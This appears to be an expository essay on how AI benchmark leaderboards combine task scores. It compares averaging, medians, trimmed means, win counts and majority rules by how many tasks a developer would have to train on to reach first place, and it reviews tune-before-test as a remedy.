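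With this limit, we can work out k for the top ten models on HELM Capabilities without knowing their scores on each task. Gemini 1.5 Flash, in tenth place, had a mean of 0.609, and its total score was 0.35 below the leader's. It could have gained an average of 0.391 per task, so full marks on at least one task would have taken it to first place. The same calculation gives a k of 1 for every model from second place to tenth.

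The mean is sometimes harder to manipulate than this. Suppose A scores 0.99 on all five tasks and T scores 0.70. T is 1.45 behind in total and can gain only 0.30 per task, so the developer has to train on all five. Training on only a few tasks is enough under the mean if the total deficit is small or those tasks have a lot of room for improvement.

### The median and its limit of half the tasks

Organisers who want to use the scores but worry about extreme ones can rank models by the median. T's median must then be at least as high as the best median among its rivals, which Gordienko and colleagues call the threshold. This requires half of T's scores, rounded up, to reach the threshold, so with five tasks, three must. Subtracting the number of tasks on which T already reaches the threshold gives k.

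In the five-task suite, the threshold is A's median, 0.80. T does not reach 0.80 on any task, so k is 3. If T already scored 0.80 or more on two of the five tasks, k would be 1. If T cannot reach the threshold on enough tasks even after training, k is infinite.

If training gives T full marks, every trained task reaches the threshold, since no median is above 1. Training on half the tasks, rounded up, is therefore always enough, however weak T is and however strong its rivals are. That is 29 of MMLU's 57 subjects or 12 of BIG-Bench Hard's 24 tasks. If the median were the lower of the two middle scores, BIG-Bench Hard could require 13.

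If the leader scores 0.99 on every task and model T scores 0.70 on every task, T must manipulate three tasks to win under the median and five to win under the mean. So the median can be easier to manipulate than the mean.

Counting the tasks on which T must improve also leaves out how much it must improve. In the original suite, T can tie for first by median by raising its scores from 0.76 to 0.80 on three tasks, a total gain of 0.12. Under the mean, it needs a total gain of 0.86. A developer who can make large gains on one task will prefer the mean, but one who can make only small gains on several tasks will find the median much easier.

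### Both rules on five long-context tasks

Stanford CRFM published the full scores for HELM Long Context, which makes it possible to work out k for a real leaderboard by hand. The tasks test whether models can use very long inputs, with 100 examples of each:

- SQuAD asks questions that one passage answers, hidden among many irrelevant passages.
- HotPotQA asks questions that need several passages.
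- Novel quiz has multiple-choice questions about the plot of a novel.
- Novel summary scores a summary by how closely its wording overlaps with a reference summary.
- MRCR asks the model to reproduce one particular reply from a long conversation with many similar requests.

The table has five of the eleven models. The values of k assume that training brings full marks.

| Model | SQuAD | HotPotQA | Novel quiz | Novel summary | MRCR | Mean | k (mean) | k (median) |
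|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.588 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.151 | 0.216 | 0.527 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.161 | 0.215 | 0.519 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.176 | 0.171 | 0.469 | 1 | 2 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.110 | 0.099 | 0.392 | 2 | 2 |

Under the mean, seven of the ten models behind GPT-4.1 need one task to reach first place and three need two. Under the median, six need one and four need two. Even Amazon Nova Pro, which came last, needs only two under either rule.

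The scores also support the usual complaints that the median discards too much information and leaves models tied. HotPotQA is the median score for each of the eleven models, so ranking by median would be the same as ranking by HotPotQA alone. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick would tie at 0.55, although their means differ. With 57 tasks, the same task would be much less likely to be the median for every model, and organisers could use the mean to break ties. But the median would still ignore a complete failure on just under half of the tasks.

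The mean has a different weakness here. The summary scores run only from 0.110 to 0.176, so the biggest difference between any two models adds just 0.013 to the mean. Llama 4 Scout had the highest summary score and still came eighth. But a model that had memorised the reference summaries could gain over 0.8 on this task, which would add more than 0.16 to its mean. Summarisation is therefore one of the best tasks to train on to manipulate the mean, even though it matters least in an honest comparison.

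Such a gain would at least be easy to notice. Gemini 2.0 Flash would need to raise its summary score from 0.151 to about 0.45 to match GPT-4.1's average score through this task alone, and no other model scores above 0.18 on the task.

### Averaging different kinds of score

The summary scores illustrate Zhang and Hardt's objection that equal differences on two tasks may not matter equally. In *Vote'n'Rank* (2022), Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues likewise note that averaging implies that all the metrics are of the same kind. Some criteria, such as how easy a model is to interpret, may only allow a ranking, which leaves no meaningful differences to average.

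Organisers can partly answer this objection by rescaling the scores first. WildBench scores run from 1 to 10, and HELM Capabilities converts them so that 1 becomes 0 and 10 becomes 1. Without this step, WildBench would have far outweighed the other four tasks in the average. But a shared scale from 0 to 1 does not make the metrics comparable, since the summary scores already run from 0 to 1 in principle.

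Researchers who train programs to play Atari games have a more informative way to rescale. As Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) describe in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, they choose two reference points for each game, usually the score of a program that plays at random and the score of an average human. The normalised score is

(score − random score) / (human score − random score),

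so random play gets 0 and an average human gets 1. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing gives 0.25. If people average 0.90, a model with 0.80 gets (0.80 − 0.25) / (0.90 − 0.25), or about 0.85.

Suppose the organisers of a long-context leaderboard decided that a good human summary would get 0.20 for word overlap, and used 0 and 0.20 as reference points. GPT-4.1's summary score would become 0.87 and Amazon Nova Pro's 0.55, so the difference between them would noticeably affect the average. But a model that had memorised the reference summaries would get a normalised score of 5, which would make manipulation far more rewarding. The organisers could prevent this by capping normalised scores at 1. Nova Pro could then gain at most 0.45 on the task, compared with 0.89 on the original scale.

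With a cap, a model that really does write better summaries than people would get no credit for being better. Choosing the reference points also takes judgement, and different choices give tasks different weights. But if the reference points are fixed in advance, a model's normalised score doesn't depend on which other models are listed, which preserves one of the mean's main attractions.

### Limiting the effect of one large gain

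Agarwal and colleagues warn that a few outlier tasks can easily dominate a mean. Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked first on HELM Capabilities mainly because of its Omni-MATH score, while other models scored highest on the remaining four tasks.

If the score is genuine, supporters of averaging can reply that a model that is much better at mathematics and slightly worse at other things may well be the best overall. They can also point out that Atari scores have no fixed maximum, while scores between 0 and 1 limit how much one task can change the mean. On a suite of 57 tasks, the largest possible gain on one task adds less than 0.018 to the mean. But the leading models often differ by less than that, so a gain on one task could still change their ranking.

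A trimmed mean addresses the problem more directly by leaving out each model's highest and lowest scores. With one score dropped at each end, A's trimmed mean in the five-task suite is 0.80 and T's is 0.76. If T gets full marks on task 1, that score becomes its highest and is dropped, so its trimmed mean stays at 0.76. If T gets full marks on two tasks, only one of those scores is dropped, and T overtakes A with 0.84. So k is 1 under the mean, 2 under this trimmed mean and 3 under the median.

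The protection is only partial because when a new top score drops out, the model's previous top score counts again. Training on one task can therefore still help a model whose scores are uneven.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the top 25% and bottom 25% of scores and averages the rest. On a suite of 24 tasks, it drops six scores at each end. Full marks on 18 tasks would always be enough for first place, because the 12 remaining scores would all be full marks. Under the median, full marks on 12 tasks would be enough, while the plain mean can require them on all 24.

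They proposed the interquartile mean because the same learning method gives different results each time a researcher trains a program with it, not as a defence against manipulation. They trained programs with five methods, 100 times each, on 26 Atari games, and took the interquartile mean over all the runs on all the games. With the median, researchers needed about 25 runs to detect a 25% improvement reliably and about 100 runs to detect a 10% improvement. With the interquartile mean, they needed fewer. A language-model leaderboard usually tests one finished model, so it has no repeated training runs to combine, and trimming would have to remove whole tasks instead.

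A trimmed mean would lose some of what supporters of averaging wanted from the mean. It leaves out T's score of 0.10 on task 1, which a customer who needs a model for that kind of work would want to know about.

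## The case for counting wins

A leaderboard that counts wins uses each task only to put the models in order, and then combines the orders. So in the five-task suite, T's developer needs to train on four tasks to put T first by mean win rate, but on only one to put it first by mean score. But researchers mostly recommended ordinal rules because different tasks often have different units, and they doubted that it makes sense to add the results together.

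### Comparing scores only within a task

HELM Lite, released in December 2023, tested about thirty models on nine kinds of task. It scored multiple-choice exams by the share of correct answers. It scored some short written answers by F1, which measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of a reference answer, and translations by BLEU-4, which measures how many short runs of words a translation shares with a reference translation. On an exam with four options per question, a score of 0.25 is no better than guessing, but on BLEU-4 it can mean a usable translation.

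Liang and colleagues rejected averaging because they considered it "dubious semantically" to average different metrics, though they accepted that an average would be easy to understand and would mean something by itself. Mean win rate requires only that a higher score on a task is better than a lower one on the same task. The choice of rule mattered because no model was best at everything. GPT-4 came first overall, but Yi 34B was best at answering questions about stories, and GPT-4 Turbo was best on medical exams.

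*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) makes the same argument with an imaginary pentathlon of archery, basketball, cycling, synchronized swimming and tennis. Adding cycling times to basketball scores would be odd, but the organisers can rank the athletes in each event and combine the rankings with a voting rule. They can also give some events more weight than others.

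Supporters of averaging can reply that organisers should put the scores on a common scale first. Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022), in *What are the best systems?*, object that rescaling doesn't account for how difficult each task is, and that it is impractical for metrics with no upper limit. They give an invented example with three systems and six tasks, in which lower scores are better:

| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Task 6 | Sum of scores | Sum of places |
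|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.3 | 5 | 10 | 0.02 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 16.72 | 13 |
| Q | 0.1 | 4 | 13 | 0.01 | 2.2 | 0.3 | 19.61 | 12 |
| R | 0.0 | 3 | 15 | 0.03 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 20.23 | 11 |

Averaging the scores puts P first and R last, almost entirely because of task 3, where the scores are largest. Adding up ranks, which is equivalent to the Borda count, gives the opposite order.

Another question, raised in *Vote'n'Rank*, is whether a very good result on one task should make up for poor results on others. Under the mean, a single large gain can cancel many small losses. Under mean win rate, a model that beats all the others on a task gets one full set of wins, the most it can get from any task, whether it wins by 0.01 or by 0.50.

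The drawback of this limit is that small differences count as much as large ones. If the organisers of HELM Long Context had counted wins, the tiny differences between summary scores would have mattered as much as the larger ones on SQuAD. An ordinal rule doesn't fix a bad metric either. Palmyra X V3 earned a full set of wins for coming first on translation in HELM Lite, but Liang and colleagues advised readers to treat that result with caution because it relied on BLEU-4.

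### The ranking that disagrees least with the tasks

Averaging aims to estimate how well a model does on a typical task. Colombo and colleagues propose an equally clear aim for ordinal rules, which is to find the Kemeny consensus. This is the ranking of the models that has the fewest disagreements with the tasks' rankings, added up over all the tasks. A disagreement is a pair of models that the consensus ranking and a task's ranking put in opposite orders.

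In the earlier example of a cycle, the three tasks ranked the models X, Y, Z; Y, Z, X; and Z, X, Y. The final ranking X, Y, Z matches the first task and disagrees with each of the others on two pairs, for a total of 4 disagreements. The ranking X, Z, Y has a total of 5. So the Kemeny method gives an answer even when the majority preferences form a cycle, although here three rankings tie with a total of 4.

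As Colombo and colleagues note, Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick proved in 1978 that this is the only rule with a certain set of attractive properties. One is that a model that beats every other model by majority always comes first. Another is that if X ranks above Y on both halves of a suite, it also ranks above Y on the whole suite.

Finding the Kemeny consensus is NP-hard in general, so Colombo and colleagues use the Borda count as an approximation. With two models, the Borda count picks the one that wins more tasks. With more models, the Borda ranking's total disagreement with the task rankings is at most five times the minimum. This guarantee is loose, but Colombo and colleagues cite tests in which the Borda count was accurate and about ten times as fast as other approximations.

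The Borda count can still differ from the Kemeny consensus about who comes first. In Lanctot and colleagues' pentathlon, athlete C beats each of the other two in a majority of events, but ties with athlete A on Borda points. They explain that this reflects an unavoidable choice between two guarantees. The Borda count guarantees that a model that wins two separate groups of tasks also wins when the groups are combined. Other rules guarantee first place to a model that beats each rival on a majority of tasks. No voting rule can guarantee both without drawing lots.

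### What the tests of robustness tested

Several of these researchers also describe ordinal rules as more robust than the mean, but in most cases they did not test what happens when a developer trains one model on chosen tasks.

Colombo and colleagues came closest, with a simulation they call a test of "robustness to manipulation". They generated random scores for 20 systems with a known true order, on 20 tasks of 20 questions each. They then corrupted some tasks by generating scores that reversed this order, and measured how many pairs of systems were in the wrong order in the final ranking. With the mean, more than 75% of pairs were wrong after they corrupted 2, 3 or 5 tasks, depending on how far apart the systems were on the uncorrupted tasks. With a Borda count over all the individual questions, it took 5, 7 or 10 corrupted tasks to pass the same threshold. The most robust method used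 the Borda count first to rank the systems within each task and then to combine the tasks, and it took 10 or 11.

A developer who trains T changes only T's scores, whereas this corruption reversed the order of all 20 systems. The simulation also put the mean at a particular disadvantage. Systems next to each other in the true order had average scores 1 point apart on a corrupted task, but between 0 and 1 point apart on an honest one. If the gap on honest tasks was 0.2, one corrupted task had as much effect on the mean as five honest ones. This is a real danger when scores are much more widely spread on some tasks than on others, but we can learn little about k from it.

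*Vote'n'Rank* tested robustness to missing scores by deleting scores at random from three leaderboards and measuring how much the order of the top seven systems changed, averaged over 100 runs. On GLUE and SuperGLUE, Copeland's rule was more stable than the mean. On VALUE, a suite of video tasks, the two were about equally stable, while Minimax, another majority rule, did worst. The majority rules also had an advantage because they could ignore a missing score, while the mean needed a substitute. The experiment didn't include the Borda count.

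Lanctot and colleagues call voting methods more robust than Elo ratings and a game-theory method called Nash averaging. They mean, among other things, that the results of voting depend less on which models take part.

Enevoldsen and colleagues justify using the Borda count for MTEB, one of the best-known leaderboards to count wins, partly by citing Colombo and colleagues' finding that it is more robust for comparing language systems. That finding rests on evidence about reversed rankings and noise, so we still have to calculate k to find out how well the Borda count resists manipulation by a developer.

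### How many tasks a developer needs under mean win rate

Training T on a task helps it against a rival in two ways. T's own win rate rises, and the rival's win rate falls if T overtakes it. Gordienko and colleagues call the total effect the pairwise gain.

The effect of training on a task is easiest to calculate in Borda points. If training moves T from fourth place to first on a task, T gains 3 points. A rival that was ahead of T on that task loses 1 point, so T gains 4 points relative to that rival. T gains only 3 points relative to a rival that was already behind it. Dividing the points on a task by the number of models converts them to win rates.

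In the five-task suite, T is fourth on every task, so each trained task closes the gap to every rival by 4 points. T needs four trained tasks to pass A, which starts 15 points ahead, three to pass B, which starts 10 ahead, and two to pass C, which starts 5 ahead. T has to pass all three, so k is 4.

With only one rival, the developer could sort the tasks by pairwise gain and train first on those with the largest gains, as when scores are averaged. With several rivals, the developer has to find one set of tasks that works against all of them. Gordienko and colleagues write this as an integer program with an inequality for each rival and a variable x for each task, which is 1 if the developer trains on the task and 0 if not.

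In the earlier suite with rivals X, Y and Z, T was third on every task and started 6 points behind X and 2 points behind each of the others. The developer has to choose as few tasks as possible while satisfying:

- against X: 3x₁ + 3x₂ + 3x₃ + 3x₄ + 2x₅ ≥ 6
- against Y: 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ + 2x₄ + 3x₅ ≥ 2
- against Z: 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + 3x₄ + 3x₅ ≥ 2

Any two of the first four tasks satisfy all three inequalities, but task 5 plus one other closes only 5 points of the 6-point gap with X. If the tasks have different costs, the developer minimises the total cost instead, subject to the same inequalities.

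There is also a simple lower limit on k that needs no software. With n models, the largest possible pairwise gain on a task is n points, when T goes from last to first and overtakes the rival. This is 1 in terms of win rate. With m tasks, k is therefore at least

m × (the leader's mean win rate − T's mean win rate).

If T's mean win rate is 0.4 lower than the leader's, the developer has to train on at least 40% of the suite.

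If A is first and T last on every task, A's mean win rate is 1 and T's is 1/n, so k is at least m(1 − 1/n). Here k is exactly that bound rounded up, because no other rival ever has more points than A. For the five-task suite, 5 × (1 − 1/4) is 3.75, so k is 4. On a suite of 24 tasks, a developer in this position would need 18 tasks with 4 models and 22 with 10. If there are more models than tasks, the developer needs every task.

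The mean has a similar limit, since no task can raise T's score by more than 1. But models' mean scores are often close together, while their win rates are usually further apart. In the five-task suite, T trails A by 0.172 on mean score and by 0.75 on mean win rate.

MTEB's multilingual results show the same pattern. With 12 models, training on one task can close a gap by at most 12 Borda points. The last-placed model, all-MiniLM-L6, has 418 points and the leader has 1,375, so its developer would have to train it on at least 80 of the 132 tasks to put it first. Its mean score is 0.414, compared with 0.632 for the leader. If training brought full marks, it would need at most 50 tasks to come first by mean score. The second-placed model, GritLM-7B, would need at least 10 tasks under the Borda count and at most 9 under the mean. For each of the 11 models behind the leader, the minimum number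 of tasks under the Borda count is higher than the maximum under the mean.

### Where counting wins gives less protection

The advantage is smaller for models near the top. If the leader is first on every task and T is always in place r, then k is m(1 − 1/r), rounded up. A model that is always second needs half of the suite, compared with nine tenths for a model that is always tenth. In the five-task suite, B needs three tasks and C needs four.

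Models near the top of a real leaderboard also tend to beat each other on some tasks, which lowers k further. Suppose A and T take the first two places on all 57 tasks of a suite, and A wins 30 of them. A is only 3 points ahead, and training T to win a task that A had won closes the gap by 2 points, so T can overtake A by training on two such tasks.

Sometimes the mean is harder to manipulate. In the earlier example, where A scores 0.99 on every task and T scores 0.70, the developer has to manipulate all five tasks to put T ahead of A under the mean. If no other model scores between them, T is second on every task, and manipulating three tasks is enough under mean win rate.

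The score gains needed to manipulate a ranking can also be much smaller under mean win rate. On HELM Long Context, Gemini 2.0 Flash could have beaten every other model on summarisation by raising its score from 0.151 to 0.18, which would barely have changed its average score. A developer trying to manipulate mean win rate has to train on more tasks, but the gain on each can be small enough to look like ordinary progress.

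### Pairwise majority and its limit of half the tasks

Under pairwise majority, T has to do at least as well as each rival on half or more of the tasks, which means three of the five. For any one rival, k is the number of extra tasks T needs to reach this target. A, B and C are ahead of T on all five tasks, so T needs three extra tasks against each of them. Any three will do, because training on a task moves T ahead of all its rivals on that task. So k is 3, compared with 4 under mean win rate.

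The best choice of tasks is less obvious when different rivals are ahead of T on different tasks, as in this suite:

| Place | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | X | X | X | Y | Y |
| 2nd | Z | Z | Y | Z | T |
| 3rd | T | T | T | T | X |
| 4th | Y | Y | Z | X | Z |

T loses to each rival by three tasks to two, so winning one more task could put it ahead of any one of them. X is ahead of T on tasks 1, 2 and 3, Y on tasks 3, 4 and 5, and Z on tasks 1, 2 and 4. No single task appears in all three lists. Training on task 3, for example, would put T ahead of X and Y but not Z. Training on tasks 3 and 4 would put T ahead of all three, so k is 2.

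Gordienko and colleagues use another integer program for this. It has the same yes-or-no variables, but for each rival it counts only the chosen tasks on which that rival beat T.

If training on a task is always enough to put T first on it, the developer never needs to train on more than half the tasks, rounded up, whatever the scores are. Training on that many means T does at least as well as every rival on at least half the suite. The maximum is the same for the median.

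On a suite with an even number of tasks, training T on half of them might only give it a tie. If A was ahead of T on all 24 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, training T on 12 would leave the two models with 12 wins each. Gordienko and colleagues count this as success because no model beats T. If organisers required T to win outright, the developer would need to train it on 13 tasks.

Pairwise majority and mean win rate are both ordinal, but they differ a lot in how well they protect against broad manipulation. To rank first, a model that is last on every task never needs to manipulate more than half of the tasks under pairwise majority, but it may need to manipulate all of them under mean win rate. This is because pairwise majority counts a win by 29 tasks to 28 the same as a win by 57 to 0, so once the model has a narrow majority over every rival, its results on the remaining tasks no longer matter.

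### When majorities form cycles

The usual objection to pairwise majority is that it may not produce a winner. The strongest possible winner is a Condorcet winner, a model that beats every other model by majority. Gordienko and colleagues found one on each benchmark, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, so cycles didn't affect first place, although they could still occur lower down.

SuperGLUE is a counterexample, because *Vote'n'Rank* found no Condorcet winner among the benchmark's 22 systems when every task had equal weight. The result depended on the weights. When the reading tasks BoolQ and MultiRC each had half the weight, no system beat the language model T5.

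In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko and colleagues looked for conditions under which cycles are impossible. As voters, they used measurements such as accuracy, response time and answer length on the same MMLU subject. On formal logic, these three measurements produced a cycle. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on time and length. By trying different sets of three measurements, they found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

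Any one of three conditions is enough to prevent cycles. The theorems that show this are about voters in general, so they also apply when the voters are tasks.

- **Single-peaked rankings.** The models can be arranged along a line so that each voter has a favourite point and likes models less the further they are from it in either direction. For example, the line might run from models that specialise in code to models that specialise in prose. Of any three models, the one in the middle is then never last for any voter. In the cycle X, Y, Z; Y, Z, X; Z, X, Y, each model is last once, so none of them could be in the middle.
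- **Group-separable rankings.** Any set of three or more models can be split into two groups so that each voter puts one whole group above the other. Voters may disagree about which group is better. For instance, accuracy might favour all the large models and speed all the small ones.
- **Near-agreement.** No two voters disagree about more than one pair of models. It follows that all the disagreements in the suite are about the same pair, which must be neighbours in the ranking. One disputed pair isn't enough to make a cycle.

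The first two conditions guarantee a consistent ranking only when the number of voters is odd, so they could apply to MMLU's 57 tasks but not to BIG-Bench Hard's 24. Near-agreement guarantees one for any number of voters, but dozens of tasks seem unlikely to meet it, because it fails whenever two tasks disagree about two pairs of models.

Even when these conditions fail, cycles can be rare. Gordienko and colleagues tested 198,702 combinations of models, measurements and subjects, and pairwise majority gave a consistent ranking in 93.65% of them, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. There were no cycles when the voters were three versions of accuracy, but when they were accuracy, time and length, the ranking was consistent only 80.84% of the time. The tasks in a suite like MMLU all measure accuracy, which is a reason to expect few cycles there too, though rankings are more likely to agree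 across versions of accuracy on one subject than across 57 subjects. Organisers can check for cycles quickly by computer, since even the 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard form only about 10 million pairs.

A leaderboard that passes this check could still develop a cycle after a developer trains a model. In the suite with X, Y, Z and T above, X starts as the Condorcet winner and T loses to every other model. If the developer trains T on task 2 alone, T beats X and Z by three tasks to two but still loses to Y. X still beats Y, so T, X and Y now form a cycle and there is no Condorcet winner.

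Organisers therefore need a backup rule. *Beyond Arrow* suggests publishing a shortlist, the smallest group of models whose members all beat every model outside it. Lanctot and colleagues favour maximal lotteries, which give each model a probability of winning. Copeland's rule, in the version that *Vote'n'Rank* uses, ranks each model by the number of rivals it beats minus the number that beat it. It often produces ties. On GLUE's list of 30 systems it produced 6, while the Borda count produced none.

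The backup rule can make manipulation easier. After training on task 2, T is on the shortlist with X and Y, and all three tie for first under Copeland's rule because each beats two rivals and loses to one. The developer had to train T on two tasks to make it a weak Condorcet winner, but training on one is enough to move it from last place to a tie for first.

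## The case for changing how models are tested

Counting wins can force a developer to train on more tasks than averaging does, but under either rule a developer who trains on enough tasks comes first. Gordienko and colleagues accept that no reasonable rule is immune to manipulation. Some researchers therefore want to change the testing procedure instead of the scoring rule. Organisers control which tasks a model faces and what happens to it before they score it, whereas they cannot stop customers from rewarding the top model or limit what a developer spends on training.

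### A game between organisers and developers

In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) treat a leaderboard as a two-stage game. The organisers first commit to a testing procedure. The developers see it and then simultaneously decide how much benchmark-specific training to do. Economists call this a Stackelberg game.

Each model has an underlying ability, which its developer knows but the organisers don't. Its score depends on this ability and on how much benchmark-specific training it has had. The developer's payoff is the reward for the model's rank minus the cost of any extra training. The organisers want the ranking to match the order of ability, at the lowest cost to themselves.

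Chen and colleagues make these assumptions about training:

- With equal training, the abler model scores higher.
- More training never lowers a score, but each step adds less than the one before, and the score eventually levels off.
- A weaker model needs more training than an abler one to reach the same score, and this difference never shrinks as the target score rises.
- Each further step costs at least as much as the previous one.

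Here is an invented example with two models, P and Q, of which P is the abler:

| Target score | Steps P needs | Steps Q needs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.85 | 200 | 400 | 200 |

### Why the developers may never settle

In a Nash equilibrium, no developer could do better by changing only its own choice. Chen and colleagues prove that if this game has an equilibrium, the models rank in order of ability.

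Suppose there were an equilibrium in which Q is first with 0.85 after 400 steps and P is second with 0.80 after none. Q's developer could save 300 steps by dropping back to 0.80 and giving up first place, so first place must be worth at least 300 steps. But P's developer could take first place with just over 200 steps, so it would train too, and the situation is not an equilibrium.

However, an equilibrium may not exist. If there is one, the weakest model is last, so its developer has no reason to pay for training. The next model up beats it without any training, so its developer doesn't pay either, and the same reasoning applies all the way to the top. The only possible equilibrium is therefore one in which nobody does any extra training. (The proof assumes that ties go to the abler model.)

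Now suppose first place is worth 150 steps more than second. Q can overtake an untrained P with just over 100 steps, so its developer trains it. P's developer then trains P enough to retake the lead, and Q's developer trains further. Eventually, retaking first place would require more training than it is worth to Q's developer, so Q's developer stops. P's developer then has no reason to continue the extra training, but if it stops too, Q's developer has a reason to start again. The same thing happens on any leaderboard where overtaking the next model takes less training than the higher rank is worth.

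The incentive to manipulate a leaderboard depends on how rewards are spread across ranks. If only first place is rewarded, developers compete hardest at the top. If the top ten models all get the same reward, the incentive is strongest around tenth place. If rewards fall gradually with rank, the incentive is weaker at every rank.

The problem also depends on how close the scores are. Chen and colleagues expect it on benchmarks that the best models have nearly mastered, such as MMLU, and on very hard ones where every model does badly. Scores have been getting closer on LM Arena, a major leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, found that between July 2024 and September 2026 the gap between the leader and the 10th model shrank by 53%, and the gap between the leader and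 the 50th by 66%.

Chen and colleagues state in their abstract that current benchmarks have no equilibrium, which is more than their theorem proves. The theorem applies only where overtaking a competitor takes little enough extra training for the higher rank to be worth it, and they did not measure what a higher rank is worth. It also rules out only equilibria in which each developer chooses a fixed amount of training. Developers might instead vary the amount unpredictably, and a weaker model could then sometimes come first.

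### Giving every model the same training first

Chen and colleagues' remedy is tune-before-test, in which the organisers give every model the same short training on the benchmark's task before scoring it. Suppose P and Q get 200 steps each, and P now scores 0.85. Q needs 400 steps in total to match that, so its developer would have to add 200. Without the common tuning, 100 would have been enough. If the developer is willing to add at most 150 steps to take first place, it no longer has a reason to train Q, and P stays first.

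The same argument applies to any two neighbouring models. Common tuning raises the score that the weaker model has to beat, and the weaker model's disadvantage does not shrink as scores rise, so more tuning never makes overtaking easier. The organisers' best choice is the smallest amount of tuning that leaves no developer with an incentive to overtake.

To estimate how quickly the cost rises, Chen and colleagues rescale each model's score so that 0 is its lowest attainable level and 1 its highest. They then fit the curve

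log(score / (1 − score)) = α + β log(1 + steps),

where α reflects the model's starting level and β how fast it improves. If two models have the same β and the same attainable levels, and the weaker one starts d steps behind, then after D steps of common tuning it is d × (1 + D) steps behind. A 10-step lead becomes a 1,010-step lead after 100 steps of tuning. The lead grows faster still if the abler model also has a higher β.

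The guarantee is less secure when developers' costs differ widely. Chen and colleagues show that their model can include such differences if each developer's effort is measured by its cost. But the assumption about effort gaps must then hold for gaps in cost, and it could fail if the weaker model's developer pays much less for computing.

### The Winogrande case study

Chen and colleagues tested this on Winogrande, a benchmark that asks which person or thing a pronoun refers to. They took five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and used size as a stand-in for ability. They trained each model for up to 3,000 steps, with eight examples per step, and fitted a curve to its accuracy.

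Without common tuning, one of the models could have overtaken the next with 18 extra steps (144 examples). After 3,000 steps of common tuning, it would have needed at least 384,668 extra steps.

The larger number is extrapolated from the fitted curves. Nobody trained a model for 384,668 steps, which is about 128 times as long as the longest run in the experiment and would use about 3.1 million examples. This far beyond the data, a small error in the level at which a curve flattens out could change the answer enormously.

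The models also differed in size much more than close competitors usually do. On another benchmark, HellaSwag, Chen and colleagues found that no amount of further training would let a smaller model catch a larger one, and they expect real rivals to be closer in ability. For two models that learn equally fast and start 18 steps apart, the formula above gives 18 × 3,001, or about 54,000 steps. If they start one step apart, it gives about 3,000. Overtaking would still take many more steps under common tuning, but the increase would be far smaller than the headline figure suggests.

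The amount of tuning needed depends on the value of a higher rank. For the pair of models hardest to stabilise, Chen and colleagues estimate that about 4 steps would be enough if moving up one place were worth 1,000 steps of training. This rule of thumb ignores constant factors and relies on the more capable model learning about three times as fast as the other. If both learned at the same speed, they would need about 72 steps. Even that is little training, so the greater burden is having to tune every model on every task.

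### Whether tasks agree more after tuning

Tune-before-test predates the game. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) proposed it in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, first released in July 2025, to compare models that had received different amounts of preparation for a benchmark. They tested 61 open models on 24 benchmarks, with and without tuning, and measured how similarly each pair of benchmarks ranked the models.

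Their measure, Kendall's tau, is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they agree on half of the pairs of models. The average rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so two benchmarks went, on average, from agreeing on 76% of pairs of models to 88%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The biggest outlier, the question-answering benchmark NQ-Open, rose from an average of 0.23 to 0.74.

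Zhang and colleagues have some evidence against the idea that benchmarks agree more because tuning has distorted them all in the same way. Before any tuning, they ranked models without chat training by how well they predicted ordinary text from 2025. This ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after tuning, with an average tau of 0.78. For models with chat training, the average tau was only 0.51.

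Much of the agreement comes from differences in size, since large models tend to beat small ones at everything. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the average tau rose only from 0.19 to 0.28, so two benchmarks still ranked about 36% of model pairs in opposite orders. Tuning therefore helps much less with the close contests near the top of a leaderboard, where the incentive to manipulate is strongest.

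Under mean win rate, k tends to be lower when the top models split the wins, so more agreement between tasks could also raise k. Zhang and colleagues did not calculate k, so the size of this effect is unknown.

The public leaderboard LM-Harmony already uses their method, fine-tuning every model on the same training set for each task. It is meant for people who plan to fine-tune a model on their own data.

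### Tuning without a training set

Many benchmarks have no suitable training data. The mathematics competition AIME has no official training set, and MMLU's training set is largely reading-comprehension questions, although the test mostly measures knowledge. Organisers can use data from elsewhere, but the choice affects the scores. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) tuned one model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four sources, and its accuracy on the mathematics benchmark MATH500 varied by more than 16 points.

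They propose using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to answer and gets a reward for success. It has two stages:

1. The model practises on a single question with a known answer, mainly to learn the format.
2. It answers the benchmark's own questions many times without seeing the correct answers. For each question, the most common answer counts as correct, and the model gets a reward for giving it.

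Using a different example in the first stage changed accuracy on MATH500 by less than one point. To check whether the models were just learning the test questions, Wang and Heckel tuned them on half of the questions and tested them on the other half. The scores on the two halves were almost the same.

Versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with extra training for mathematical reasoning scored about 27 points higher on average than the original in the results their developers reported. The gap almost disappeared after every model had the same tuning. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's answers, kept a consistent lead, so the shared tuning does not make all models equal.

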